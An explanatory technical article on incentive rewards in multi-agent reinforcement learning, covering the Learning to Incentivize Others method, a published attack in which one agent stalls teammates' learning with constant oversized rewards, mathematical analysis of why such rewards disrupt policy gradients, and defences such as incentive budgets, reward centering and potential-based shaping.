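# Limits on incentive rewards and incentive-independent exploration in multi-agent reinforcement learning

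## How learning agents reward one another, and how one of them can stop the rest from learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical scores, called rewards, for what it does. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such programs learn at once in a shared environment, such as robots in a warehouse or cars at a junction. Each normally learns from its own rewards, but groups often do better when their members can also reward one another, and researchers have built several methods that allow this. However, a program that learns from whatever rewards it receives will also learn from faulty or hostile ones. In one published experiment, a single member of a team stopped the others from learning their task by giving them excessive rewards. Proposed protections include limiting how much a learner counts rewards from others and guaranteeing an amount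 of experimentation that those rewards cannot eliminate.

### Agents, policies and returns

An agent is a program that learns. At each time step it observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one complete run from a starting state to an end. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards, usually with later rewards weighted less by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent's policy gives the probability of choosing each available action in every state. The agent learns by changing those probabilities to increase its expected return.

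Policy-gradient methods do this directly. In the basic version, an algorithm called REINFORCE that Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, derives from first principles, the agent plays out an episode and then, for each step $t$, changes the parameters $\theta$ of its policy by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta \, G_t \, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

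Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, $G_t$ is the return that followed, and $\beta$ is a small step size. Moving the parameters along the gradient term makes that action more likely. The return scales the move, and a negative return reverses its direction.

Any single update is noisy, but over many episodes, actions that bring higher returns than their alternatives become more probable, and the others become less so. The method therefore works only if the agent keeps trying different actions and those actions lead to different returns. Both conditions normally hold, so they are easy to overlook.

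Agents that share an environment can each learn competently and still do badly as a group. In a social dilemma, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each individual has a private reason not to. The standard small example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan et al., 2026) uses a version in which both players get -1 if both cooperate and -2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets -3. Defecting therefore earns a player exactly 1 more, whatever the other player does. Two agents that each follow their own gradient tend to drift into mutual defection, where each gets -2 instead of the -1 they would get by both cooperating.

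A sequential social dilemma spreads the same conflict over many steps. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) defines it as a game in which agents that each follow their individually best policy all earn less than they would under a cooperative plan that a single defector could exploit.

One remedy is to change the rewards. The task reward is what an agent gets from the environment. An incentive is an extra reward that one agent, the sender, gives another, the recipient. The shaped reward is the sum of the task reward and incentives. The learning method needs no other change because, as Altmann and colleagues describe it, the shaped reward simply replaces the task reward in the data the agent learns from. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an incentive of a little over 1 for cooperating, and nothing for defecting, is enough to get the recipient to cooperate. The drawback is that the update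 uses only the total, so it cannot distinguish task reward from incentives.

### Learning to Incentivize Others

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), a method in which agents learn for themselves what to reward. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, a neural network that takes in the agent's own observation and the actions the other agents have just chosen, and outputs a reward for each of those agents.

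A simpler design would add "give the other agent a reward of 2" to the list of ordinary actions. Yang and colleagues tried that too, and they explain why it struggles. Reinforcement learning credits an action with what happens later in the same episode, but a reward from another agent changes the recipient's behaviour only after many updates, which usually span many episodes. In the episode when it gives the reward, the sender loses some of its own reward and may see no benefit.

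LIO gets round this by building the recipient's learning into the sender's calculation. A round begins with all the agents playing an episode. At every step each recipient $j$ adds up

$$r^{j} = r^{j,\text{task}} + \sum_{i \neq j} r^{i \to j}$$

that is, its task reward plus whatever the others sent it, and after the episode it makes a policy-gradient update on those totals. The agents then play a second episode with their new policies. Only now does a sender $i$ adjust its incentive function, so as to increase

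$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \, \hat r^{\,i,\text{task}}_t\Big] - \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{j \neq i} |r^{i \to j}_t|$$

The first term is the sender's own task return in the second episode. This return depends on the recipients' new policies, which depend on the rewards the sender gave them in the first episode, so the chain rule gives the effect of each reward on the sender's return. The second term is a penalty on the total size of those rewards, weighted by $\alpha$.

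LIO proved sensitive to the weight $\alpha$. If it is too high, the incentives shrink to zero before any agent has learned from them, and if it is zero, senders may give large rewards that achieve nothing. The game does not deduct incentives from anyone's task reward. The penalty exists only in the sender's own learning objective, so it restrains only a sender that runs LIO as designed.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Yang and colleagues could work out the dynamics exactly. Let $\eta_C$ be the payment for cooperating and $\eta_D$ the payment for defecting. At each update the recipient's probability of cooperating moves in proportion to

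$$\eta_C - \eta_D - 1$$

where the 1 is the extra task reward for defecting. The gap between the two payments does the work. The sender's updates raise $\eta_C$ and lower $\eta_D$, and the paper contains a proof that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation. In the experiments their joint reward did come close to -2, the cooperative optimum. When one LIO agent faced an ordinary policy-gradient learner, however, the joint reward settled near -3: the LIO agent had learned to defect while paying its partner to cooperate. Even with nobody behaving maliciously, the power to pay gave one side an advantage over the other.

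### The Escape Room

Yang and colleagues also designed a new game, the Escape Room. In ER(N,M), N agents move between a start position, a lever and a door. The door opens only if M of them pull the lever. Another agent can then go through it, which earns that agent +10 and ends the episode. An agent receives −1 for pulling the lever or for moving while too few agents are at the lever, and 0 for staying put. In LIO's version, an episode ends after 5 steps if nobody has escaped. At each step, the agents commit to and disclose their actions before the incentive functions compute any rewards, so a sender can make its reward conditional on the recipient pulling the lever.

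The best possible joint return in ER(2,1) is 9, because one agent earns 10 at the door and the other loses 1 at the lever. In ER(3,2) it is 8, because two agents have to pull. With task rewards alone, no agent has a reason to pull the lever, since doing so leaves it with -1. If one agent in ER(2,1) gives the other a reward of 1.5 for pulling, the recipient ends with 0.5, compared with 0 for standing still, and the sender keeps 8.5 of its 10.

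Over 20 runs, LIO agents came close to the optimum in both games, with a joint return near 9 for two agents and near 8 for three. A decentralised variant, in which each agent has to estimate the others' policies from their behaviour, solved both games more slowly. Agents with plain policy gradients solved neither game. They stayed at the start or went to a closed door, and their joint return was negative. Agents with "pay" as an ordinary action varied widely from run to run, sometimes solving the game and sometimes failing. The LIO agents learned to divide the labour, and those that ended up at the lever had received incentives for pulling it and almost none for anything else.

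Yang and colleagues ran a further version with fixed roles, in which one agent could use only the lever and an LIO agent could use only the door. The lever agent's average reward, including incentives, finished below zero. Their explanation is that the LIO agent did not have to keep offsetting the penalty for pulling the lever. Once early incentives had shifted the lever agent's policy towards pulling and its random exploration had faded, it might not go back to standing still even when pulling left it worse off, because an agent that has stopped trying an alternative cannot find out that it has become better.

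Well-meaning senders can also reward the wrong actions. In Cleanup, a larger game in which apples grow only if an agent clears waste from a river, one LIO agent specialised in cleaning while the other picked apples and rewarded it. Around episode 30,000 the cleaner stopped cleaning for a while, and Yang and colleagues attribute this kind of lapse to incentives for the wrong actions. Late in training, the sender's incentive function also rewarded shots of the cleaning beam that missed the waste. They suggest this was probably because the cleaner no longer missed, and the network had lost the distinction between hits and misses. The pair still did very well overall, but incentives within sensible limits were enough to disrupt the cleaner for a time.

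Those limits applied to the sender. In the Escape Room, the last layer of each incentive network kept every incentive between 0 and 2. Recipients did not check the incentives they received, and Yang and colleagues assumed that they could not reject them. How to prevent an agent from misusing its incentive function to exploit others was left as an open question. *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021), a master's thesis at Edinburgh, examines agents that are worse off for cooperating when others can send them rewards.

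Later methods improve on LIO in other respects but do not close this gap. Altmann and colleagues found that LIO's cooperation deteriorated in three of their four games when they rescaled or shifted the task rewards during training, even though the underlying dilemma stayed the same. In their own method, DRIVE, agents exchange differences between their rewards instead of learned payments. DRIVE held up much better under those changes, but it depends on truthful reports. Altmann and colleagues note that an agent that sends false responses could, in the worst case, impose unjustified penalties on its neighbours and undermine cooperation.

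### A constant payment of 50

Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *PIMbot* how the missing check can lead to harm. They set up the Escape Room with TurtleBot3 robots in the Gazebo robotics simulator, used LIO with its original hyperparameters, and turned one agent into an adversary. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the work in a longer paper, also called *PIMbot*.

In the fake-incentive attack, the adversary sends the other agents the same incentive reward whatever they do. Nikkhoo and colleagues set it at 50, reasoning that this exceeds the most an agent can get for any action in the game. It is five times the reward for escaping through the door and 25 times the largest incentive an LIO agent could send. They ran each environment ten times. The team had some success during roughly the first 1,800 episodes, but its success rate then collapsed and finished near zero.

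Nikkhoo and colleagues attribute the early successes to exploration rather than learning. The robots were still acting partly at random, and occasionally the right number of them happened to be at the lever while another was at the door. The researchers say the collapse occurs because the incentive reward is so much larger than the rest of the recipient's reward that the policy gradient is close to zero and the policy stops changing.

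The attack is simple because the adversary is a member of the team and uses the incentive channel in the ordinary way. It does not have to model anyone's learning, break into another robot or forge a message. LIO's reward limit of 2 and its cost term are both part of the sender's own network, so an adversary can leave them out. A robot with a misplaced decimal point or a stuck output could presumably do the same damage by accident.

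The experiment establishes that the vulnerability exists, but little more. Nikkhoo and colleagues report one reward size in one game. The 2026 paper repeats the setting and the result almost word for word, so the two papers amount to a single finding. The later paper mainly adds an adaptive attack that combines incentive rewards with sabotage through the adversary's own actions. Neither paper shows at what size, between 2 and 50, the rewards start to disrupt learning, which is the figure most useful for setting a limit.

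### When one agent ignores its incentives

LIO's success in the Escape Room came from agents that respond to payments. One would expect, then, that an agent which ignores its incentives harms the team, and that any safeguard which makes recipients count less of what they receive will cost some cooperation. Another experiment in the *PIMbot* papers complicates this. Under what Nikkhoo and colleagues call partial communication, the adversary learns from its task reward alone and disregards everything the others send it. It goes on sending them incentives, which it learns in the usual LIO manner. The team reached the best joint reward sooner than a team in which everyone responded:

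| Game | Episodes to converge, all agents respond (LIO) | Episodes to converge, one agent ignores incentives | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER(2,1) | 20,000 | 12,500 | 37.5% |
| ER(4,2) | 14,000 | 10,500 | 25% |

The adversary also earned more than its teammates, which was the point of the manipulation. The faster convergence came as a side effect.

Li and colleagues attribute the effect to what they call reciprocity traps. When every agent both gives incentive rewards and responds to them, each keeps adjusting to the others' changing rewards, and the group takes longer to get to the task itself. An agent whose behaviour no reward can change gives the others something fixed to adapt to. This is plausible, but there is a simpler explanation. In ER(2,1), two identical agents have to settle which of them goes to the lever, and if incentives cannot induce one of them to go, that choice is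 already partly settled. The published results do not show which explanation is right. Li and colleagues add that the effect was consistent over ten random seeds in configurations "with sufficient redundancy", meaning games where the team can manage without one of its members. However, the larger gain was in ER(2,1), which they class as having no redundancy.

In this result, only one agent ignored its incentives, and the agents that had to pull the lever still responded to theirs. If all of them had ignored incentives, each would have learned from its task reward alone, like the plain policy-gradient agents that never solved the game in Yang and colleagues' experiments. The benefit also does not carry over to every dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the adversary reached its own maximum reward, and Nikkhoo and colleagues caution that an agent which maximises only its own task reward there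 cannot help the pair reach the best joint result. So a team can apparently still succeed when some members respond weakly to incentives, or not at all, provided that any agent whose work lowers its own task reward counts enough of its incentive to make up the loss.

### The safeguards that the *PIMbot* papers recommend

In 2023 Nikkhoo and colleagues offered one tentative idea for protecting recipients: agents could keep up a certain amount of exploration that does not depend on the collaboration protocol. They thought this might not work where a problem has no optimal solution, and suggested as an alternative a central unit that manages policies and the exchange of rewards. By 2026 the list had grown. Li and colleagues recommend:

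- budgets for incentives, per time step and per episode, together with "saturation checks". They do not define the term. The natural reading is a test for the state in which a limited reward sits at its limit and no longer varies with what the agent does.
- an exploration component that is independent of received incentives.
- authentication and integrity protection for messages between robots, with sequence numbers and defences against replay, in which an attacker sends an old message again.
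- a tamper-evident log of policies, incentive transfers and critical actions, which people can audit during a run or afterwards.

They also call for rule-based safety supervisors and emergency stops near people, staged deployment, and monitoring of warning signs such as the variance of incentives, with a fallback to a cooperative baseline.

Neither paper tests these defences against its attacks, so no experiment sends the incentive of 50 to a recipient that has a budget or explores independently of incentives. The only incentive budget in the 2026 paper's algorithm applies to the adversary, which sends no more incentives until the next episode once it has exceeded that budget. Li and colleagues leave certified defences against fake incentives to future work, and they give no figures for how large a budget should be or how much exploration is enough.

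The safeguards on the list would also do different things against this attack. Authentication establishes who sent a reward, but the adversary in the *PIMbot* experiments was a legitimate member of the team and did not need to impersonate anyone. A log would show the repeated rewards of 50, but the recipients would keep learning from them until somebody intervened. Budgets and saturation checks act on the rewards that enter the recipient's update, while protected exploration acts on the range of actions available for the update to compare.

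## How an oversized incentive stalls learning

Nikkhoo and colleagues attribute the collapse to a policy gradient of zero, with "no policy change and no exploration". Li and colleagues later made the weaker claim that the gradient is close to zero. A large payment does not by itself imply either result. A policy gradient depends on the differences between returns, and adding 50 to every reward leaves those differences unchanged, even though it makes the rewards nearly equal in proportion.

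An oversized incentive can still ruin learning. It can obscure the task reward with noise, lock the recipient into whatever it tries first, or encourage it to prolong an episode. If the system clips rewards, an oversized incentive can also erase the differences in reward between actions. Each of these problems looks different in a training log and needs a different remedy, so a defence based on the vanishing-gradient explanation could easily fix the wrong one. The numbers below are illustrative calculations unless credited to a paper.

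### Why a constant payment cancels out

Suppose every episode has the same number of steps and a sender adds a constant $C$ at each one. The return from step $t$ then rises by an amount $C_t$ that depends only on how many steps remain. To find its average effect on the update, weight each action's gradient term by the probability of that action:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, C_t\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;=\; C_t\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \;=\; C_t\, \nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0$$

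The first equality holds because a probability times the gradient of its logarithm equals the gradient of the probability. The second holds because the probabilities sum to 1 for any parameters. In any single episode, the incentive pushes the policy towards the actions the agent took, but these pushes cancel when averaged over all the actions it might have taken, leaving only the gradient of the task reward.

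Yang and colleagues derived a closed-form update for the Prisoner's Dilemma that shows the same thing. The update is proportional to $\eta_C - \eta_D - 1$, where $\eta_C$ and $\eta_D$ are the incentives for cooperating and defecting. If both incentives are 50, this expression equals -1, the same as with no incentives. A recipient that follows the exact gradient therefore learns to defect just as fast as one that receives no incentives.

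In the Escape Room game ER(2,1), a success rate near zero is weak evidence that learning has stalled, because the adversary's partner may have learned correctly that pulling the lever carries a penalty of 1. Only the adversary could reward its partner for pulling the lever, and an incentive that arrives regardless gives the partner no reason to pull it. Unless the adversary pulls the lever itself, the team fails even if the constant incentive cancels perfectly.

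Besides equal episode lengths, the cancellation requires the agent to draw its actions from the same policy that it updates. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a constant reward of +1, which should teach an agent nothing, causes drift when the two policies differ. A positive constant pulls the trained policy towards the one that chose the actions.

This could easily happen by accident in a program with an exploration floor, which is a minimum probability for every action. Yang and colleagues sample from a policy with such a floor but write the update in terms of the policy without it. Suppose a program follows those equations exactly, with two actions worth 1 and 0 and a floor that makes 10% of choices random. With no incentive, the better action's probability keeps rising towards 1. With a constant incentive of 50 added to both rewards, it settles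 at about 55%, because the pull towards random choice outweighs the task reward. That would look very much like stalled learning. A program can avoid this by computing the update with the probabilities it actually sampled from. *Score Centering* instead subtracts the average of the gradient terms, so that a constant incentive cancels out.

### Noise

The cancellation holds on average, but an agent learns from samples. Consider a one-step task with two equally likely actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. Let a single parameter control $p$, the probability of the better action, through the usual logistic function. The policy-gradient update for a reward $r$ is then

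$$r\,(\mathbf{1}[a=1] - p)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a=1]$ is 1 if the agent chose the better action and 0 if it did not. With $p = 0.5$ there are only two possible updates:

| | No incentive | Constant incentive of 50 | Incentive of 50, baseline of 50.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update after the better action | 0.5 | 25.5 | 0.25 |
| Update after the worse action | 0 | -25 | 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
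| Standard deviation | 0.25 | 25.25 | 0 |

The mean is the same in every column because the incentive cancels out, but the standard deviation is 101 times larger with the incentive. Since the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, the agent needs 101², or about 10,200, times as many samples to estimate the direction equally well. For a constant incentive $C$, the factor is $(1+2C)^2$, so an incentive of 2, the most an honest LIO agent can send in the Escape Room, multiplies the number of samples needed by 25.

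Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the agent's usual return, before each update removes the problem here. With a baseline of 50.5, both actions produce the same correct update. In a longer episode, the baseline has to depend on the number of steps remaining. Over five steps with a discount factor of 0.99, an incentive of 50 per step adds about 245 to the return from the first step and 50 to the return from the last. A single average of about 148 would be off by nearly 100 at the first and last steps.

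Yang and colleagues trained their Escape Room agents with plain policy gradients, the method most exposed to this noise. They added a critic only in Cleanup. A critic is a second network that predicts the return from each state and can serve as a baseline. Nikkhoo and colleagues kept LIO's settings, so their recipients presumably had no critic either.

Logging the size and direction of the recipient's updates would show whether noise or a vanishing gradient is stalling learning. A gradient close to zero would barely move the recipient's parameters, whereas noise would make each update far larger than usual, with successive updates reversing one another. The log would be harder to interpret with Adam, a common optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, because the same noise would then produce slow, small movements that look like a vanished gradient. Yang and colleagues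 used ordinary gradient descent for the policies, which does no such scaling.

### Early commitment

The effects of noise may not even out, because the policy that an update produces also chooses the next action, so early bad luck can perpetuate itself. With an incentive of 50, every return is large and positive, so the agent makes whatever it has just done more likely, good or bad. In the example above, suppose the step size is 0.1 and the agent tries the worse action first. Without the incentive, that action earns 0 and nothing changes. With it, the update of -25 cuts the probability of the better action from 50% to about 8%, and the agent will rarely see the evidence that would correct it.

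Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call this committal behaviour. They studied it by varying the baseline, which works because subtracting a baseline of -1 from every return is the same as adding a constant incentive of 1. In their simplest test, a two-armed bandit, the agent repeatedly chooses between an arm with a reward of 1 and an arm with a reward of 0. The agent learned with the natural policy gradient, a variant whose updates do not shrink as the policy approaches certainty. When the baseline was -1, the agent ended on the zero-reward arm in 5%, 14% and 22% of 100 runs at three increasing step sizes. Chung and colleagues also prove that for any negative baseline and any fixed step size, the agent can choose the wrong arm forever with probability greater than zero.

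Noise alone does not explain this. An experiment on a three-armed bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 compared baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below the value that minimises the variance of the updates. The two settings produce exactly the same variance, but all 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best arm, while some with the lower one settled on the arm worth 0.7. In a larger test, an agent had to cross a grid of four rooms to find the best of three goals. With the baseline set 1 below the minimum-variance value, it got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Judged only by its success rate, it could be mistaken for an agent that had learned nothing.

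It is uncertain how far this applies to LIO's recipients, which use the ordinary policy gradient. Chung and colleagues prove that a learner using that method in the two-armed problem eventually finds the better arm, but it can spend a long time mostly choosing the worse arm when the baseline is negative. LIO's step size in the Escape Room was 0.0001, a thousand times smaller than in the calculation above, so commitment would have to build up over many episodes. But an incentive of 50 is far larger than any shift Chung and colleagues tried.

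When learning stalls this way, the policy becomes nearly certain early on, and different random seeds settle on different actions. A baseline near or above the usual return prevents this, because actions that return less than the baseline then produce negative updates and lose probability. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that using the expected return in each state as the baseline can guarantee that the natural policy gradient converges to the best policy. It measures commitment to an action by how quickly the probability of all the others would shrink to zero if the agent drew that action forever. It also suggests that baselines may help more by slowing this down than by reducing variance. The other remedy is to guarantee that the agent keeps sampling every action often enough. Chung and colleagues prove that this is sufficient in bandits with any bounded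 baseline if the agent corrects its updates for the altered sampling.

### Delay

So far every episode has had the same length, but in the Escape Room an agent that leaves by the door ends the episode early. An agent that receives an incentive reward at every step therefore collects more in total by keeping the episode going.

Suppose the door is open. If the agent at the door leaves at once, it collects 10 from the task and one payment of 50, a total of 60. If it stands still for all five steps, it collects 250, or about 245 after discounting. The agent at the lever also benefits from delay, since it gets only 49 (50 minus the cost of 1) if its partner leaves immediately, so both do best when nobody escapes. Ignoring the discount, standing still becomes better for the agent at the door once the payment exceeds 2.5 per step.

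Unlike noise or commitment, delay changes the average gradient. The recipient is learning correctly from a reward that now favours waiting, so more samples only reinforce the waiting. A baseline does not help either, because it leaves the average gradient unchanged. In the logs, episodes lengthen towards their limit and the recipient's total reward rises while the task success rate falls. Li and colleagues report the number of steps per episode only for their adaptive attack, not for the constant payment of 50, so the published results do not show how much of the collapse was due to waiting.

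Researchers have seen the same effect in settings without an adversary. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes agents that end up doing nothing when their rewards contain a large constant, such as the "alive bonus" that some simulated robots earn for every step they stay upright. In *ProRL* (2026), a recommender system leads a user along a path of items and earns a reward at each step. Because that reward is positive on average, the system can raise its total just by making the path longer. The remedy in both cases is to subtract the average reward from each step's reward. In the recommender, an extra step then adds nothing to the total on average, so the system has to improve the quality of the path instead.

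### Saturation

The original explanation is right in one situation. Suppose an engineer tries to protect the recipient by clipping its total reward at each step to the range from -10 to 10. Task rewards in the Escape Room run from -1 to 10, so with an incentive of 50 the unclipped total lies between 49 and 60, and clipping always reduces it to 10. This erases the task reward, which the incentive alone could not do, so pulling the lever, standing still and walking to the door all yield the same reward. If episodes have a fixed length, the average gradient is then exactly zero.

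Even then, individual updates vanish only if the agent also subtracts a baseline of 10. Without that baseline, the policy drifts at random and can settle on an arbitrary action. Where episodes vary in length, the clipped reward still favours delay, because leaving at once earns 10 and waiting five steps earns 50.

LIO adds incentives to the task reward without clipping the sum, so saturation is an unlikely explanation for the *PIMbot* collapse. It is a risk elsewhere because clipping is a common way to stabilise training. Standard methods for Atari games reduce every reward to its sign, as Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) note in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*. A constant incentive of 50 would turn all of those rewards into +1. Saturation is the easiest of the four problems to spot, since the recipient's total reward stops varying while the task reward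 still varies. Limiting each incentive before adding it to the task reward avoids the problem.

### Reward centering

Subtracting the average reward, the step that worked for the recommender, has a literature of its own. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, studied it for continuing tasks, which run on indefinitely with no episodes. In its simplest form, the agent keeps a running average $\bar R$ of its rewards, updates it at each step by

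$$\bar R \leftarrow \bar R + \beta\,(R - \bar R)$$

and learns from $R - \bar R$ instead of $R$. If a sender adds 50 to every reward, the average rises by 50 and the difference returns to what it was.

A critic can learn that returns have gone up, but the size of the increase makes this difficult. In a continuing task, a constant $c$ per step adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every state. With a discount factor of 0.99, a payment of 50 adds 5,000. The critic has to learn this offset separately for each state, and an error of 0.1% amounts to 5, half the reward for escaping through the door. Naik and colleagues give an example with three states and an average reward of 1. At a discount factor of 0.99, the values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. After centering, they are 1.01, -1.01 and -0.01, so only the useful differences remain. The offset is smaller in the Escape Room, where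 episodes last at most five steps.

To test this, Naik and colleagues added constants to the rewards in several control problems. In one, an agent decides which jobs to admit to a set of servers and earns 1, 2, 4 or 8 for each job it accepts. They shifted every reward by -8, -4, 0, 4 or 8 and trained Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, 50 times on each version. Without centering, it learned at very different speeds on the five versions, although all five had the same best policy. With centering, the learning curves were nearly alike. The same pattern appeared when the agent steered a puck, balanced a pendulum and caught falling fruit.

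Wan and colleagues repeated the test with a larger shift and more advanced algorithms. They added 100 to every reward in 15 simulated robot tasks and trained DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO, four widely used methods that all have critics. They measured performance relative to a random policy and excluded the added 100 from the score. Performance fell in 59 of the 60 combinations of task and method. PPO, the closest of the four to the policy gradients in LIO, lost between 9% and 99% of its advantage over random behaviour. In several cases the other methods did worse than random. Subtracting 100 gave similar results. A critic alone evidently does little to protect learning from a large constant. Adding centering eliminated the harm from the shift, and often improved performance even without a shift.

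Their version estimates the average from the critic's prediction errors instead of from a running average of rewards. This suits off-policy learning, in which an agent learns about one policy from actions that another policy chose, because a running average would measure the wrong policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) reports that this estimate can become unstable in deeper networks, depending on which of two definitions of the prediction error the program uses. The recipients in LIO learn from their own current behaviour, so a running average should work well enough for them, but nobody appears to have tried it. Naik and colleagues expect centering to help REINFORCE, which those recipients use, but say that this has yet to be shown.

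A larger obstacle is that the Escape Room is episodic. Naik and colleagues warn against applying centering directly to episodic tasks, because it can change which policy is best. Their example is a grid in which an agent loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal. The average reward is -1, so after centering every step is worth 0, and reaching the goal sooner no longer increases the agent's return.

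The recipient could meet this objection by centering only the incentives. The sender's constant has already changed the task by rewarding delay, and centering would undo that change. The recipient would keep a running average of the incentives from each sender, subtract that average from each incentive, and leave the task reward unchanged. Once the average settles at 50, leaving through the door is again worth 10 and standing still is worth 0, while any per-step penalty in the task remains. This method is an inference from the experiments above, none of which tested it.

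Centering subtracts the same amount whatever the recipient does, so it leaves the differences between incentives unchanged, however accurately the average is estimated. If a sender gives 50 for standing still and nothing for pulling the lever, the recipient still gets 50 more for standing still after centering. Reducing that gap requires a limit on the size of the incentives.

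## Deciding which added rewards need a cap

A cap limits how much of an added reward an agent counts at one time step. Whether to use one depends first on whether the added reward can change which behaviour is best. Some added rewards cannot, because the agent gives back at one step what it gains at another, and a cap can upset that balance. Bonuses for particular events can change the best behaviour, and so can incentives from other agents, which would be useless if they couldn't. A cap on these rewards limits the damage, but they can still change which behaviour is best.

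### Rewards that cancel out over an episode

Potential-based shaping assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is usually a rough estimate of how promising the state is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of its task reward, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor the agent already uses for its returns. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that rewards of this form leave the best policy unchanged. The reason appears when one adds them up over an episode of $N$ steps:

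$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] \;=\; \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential between the first and last is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so only the first and last remain. The agent cannot influence $\Phi(s_0)$, because it has not yet acted. If $\Phi(s_N)$ is zero, the shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, without changing their ranking.

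Suppose the state beside a door has a potential of 5, the starting state has a potential of 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Walking to the door gives a reward of 4.95. Walking back one step later gives a reward of −5, which is −4.95 after discounting, so the agent gains nothing by walking back and forth. A plain bonus of 5 for reaching the door would reward the agent on every visit.

Without the condition on the final state, shaping can make an agent prefer a worse outcome. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) describes an agent choosing between two final states. One earns 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the first is worth $100 + 10\gamma$ and the second $1{,}000\gamma$, so the agent prefers the second whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1. Grześ fixes this by treating the potential as zero in whatever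 state the episode stops, including when it stops because time runs out.

The leftover term matters most in short episodes. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) studies navigation tasks limited to 324 steps, where the term is at most $\gamma^{324}$ times the largest potential, or about 4% of it when $\gamma$ is 0.99. In the five-step Escape Room, the term can reach 95% of the largest potential for the same $\gamma$.

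A constant incentive can change the best policy if the task has a final state. If every state has a potential of -5,000 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the formula gives exactly 50 at each step. A constant 50 is therefore potential-based in a task that never ends, and it cannot change the best policy there. In a task that ends, the final potential has to be zero, so the last step would have to give 5,000. The adversary in the *PIMbot* experiments gave only 50 at that step, so its incentives favoured delay.

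Even a correct potential can mislead an agent early in training. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives an example in which the potential rises as the agent's straight-line distance to its goal shrinks, and stepping into lava ends the episode. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava gives a shaping reward of 0.5, because the potential jumps to zero, while the best step forwards gives at most 0.12. The total shaping reward over an episode is the same whether the agent dies or succeeds, so only the task reward separates the two outcomes, and the agent has to learn about that reward before it can prefer success.

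### Several learners

When several agents learn at once, each one's best policy depends on what the others do. The usual substitute for a single best policy is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged, however many agents receive it. Their proof fixes the policies of all agents but one. Shaping then changes the remaining agent's return by $-\Phi(s_0)$ for any sequence of events, so it doesn't change how that agent's policies compare.

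The theorem requires the added reward to use the learner's own discount factor and, in episodic games, a final potential of zero. The potential must also depend only on the state. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) calls this condition essential, because a term that depends on the other agents' actions can turn the game into a different one. Grześ cites a proof that each agent can have its own potential.

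The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a small two-agent game. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which earns 9, and a risky branch, where both agents then pick an action and earn 10 if they match or lose 10 if they do not. Over 100 runs of each version, agents without shaping reached the best equilibrium 72% of the time. A potential that favoured matching raised this to 100%, while one that favoured mismatching lowered it to 0%. With the latter, the agents settled on the safe branch after about 10,000 episodes, whereas unshaped agents needed 29,000 to settle.

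Even with a badly chosen potential, though, the agents never settled on mismatching, because mismatching is not an equilibrium and a potential that is zero at the end of the episode cannot make it one. Ordinary bonuses can make it an equilibrium. When Devlin and Kudenko gave the agents bonuses of 5, 10 and 30 for entering the states that lead to a mismatch, the pair learned to mismatch, since a bonus of 30 exceeds a loss of 10. A potential that is not zero at the end of the episode can have the same effect. If the game ended in the mismatch state and that state had a potential above 20, mismatching would earn more than matching.

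A potential-based reward therefore needs no cap to protect the task's equilibria. It can still prevent a team from reaching its best outcome, so the potential should be chosen as carefully as the formula.

### What a cap does to a potential-based reward

The cancellation works only if each loss is as large as the gains it offsets. If a cap reduces one large loss but not the several smaller gains it offsets, the agent keeps a net gain.

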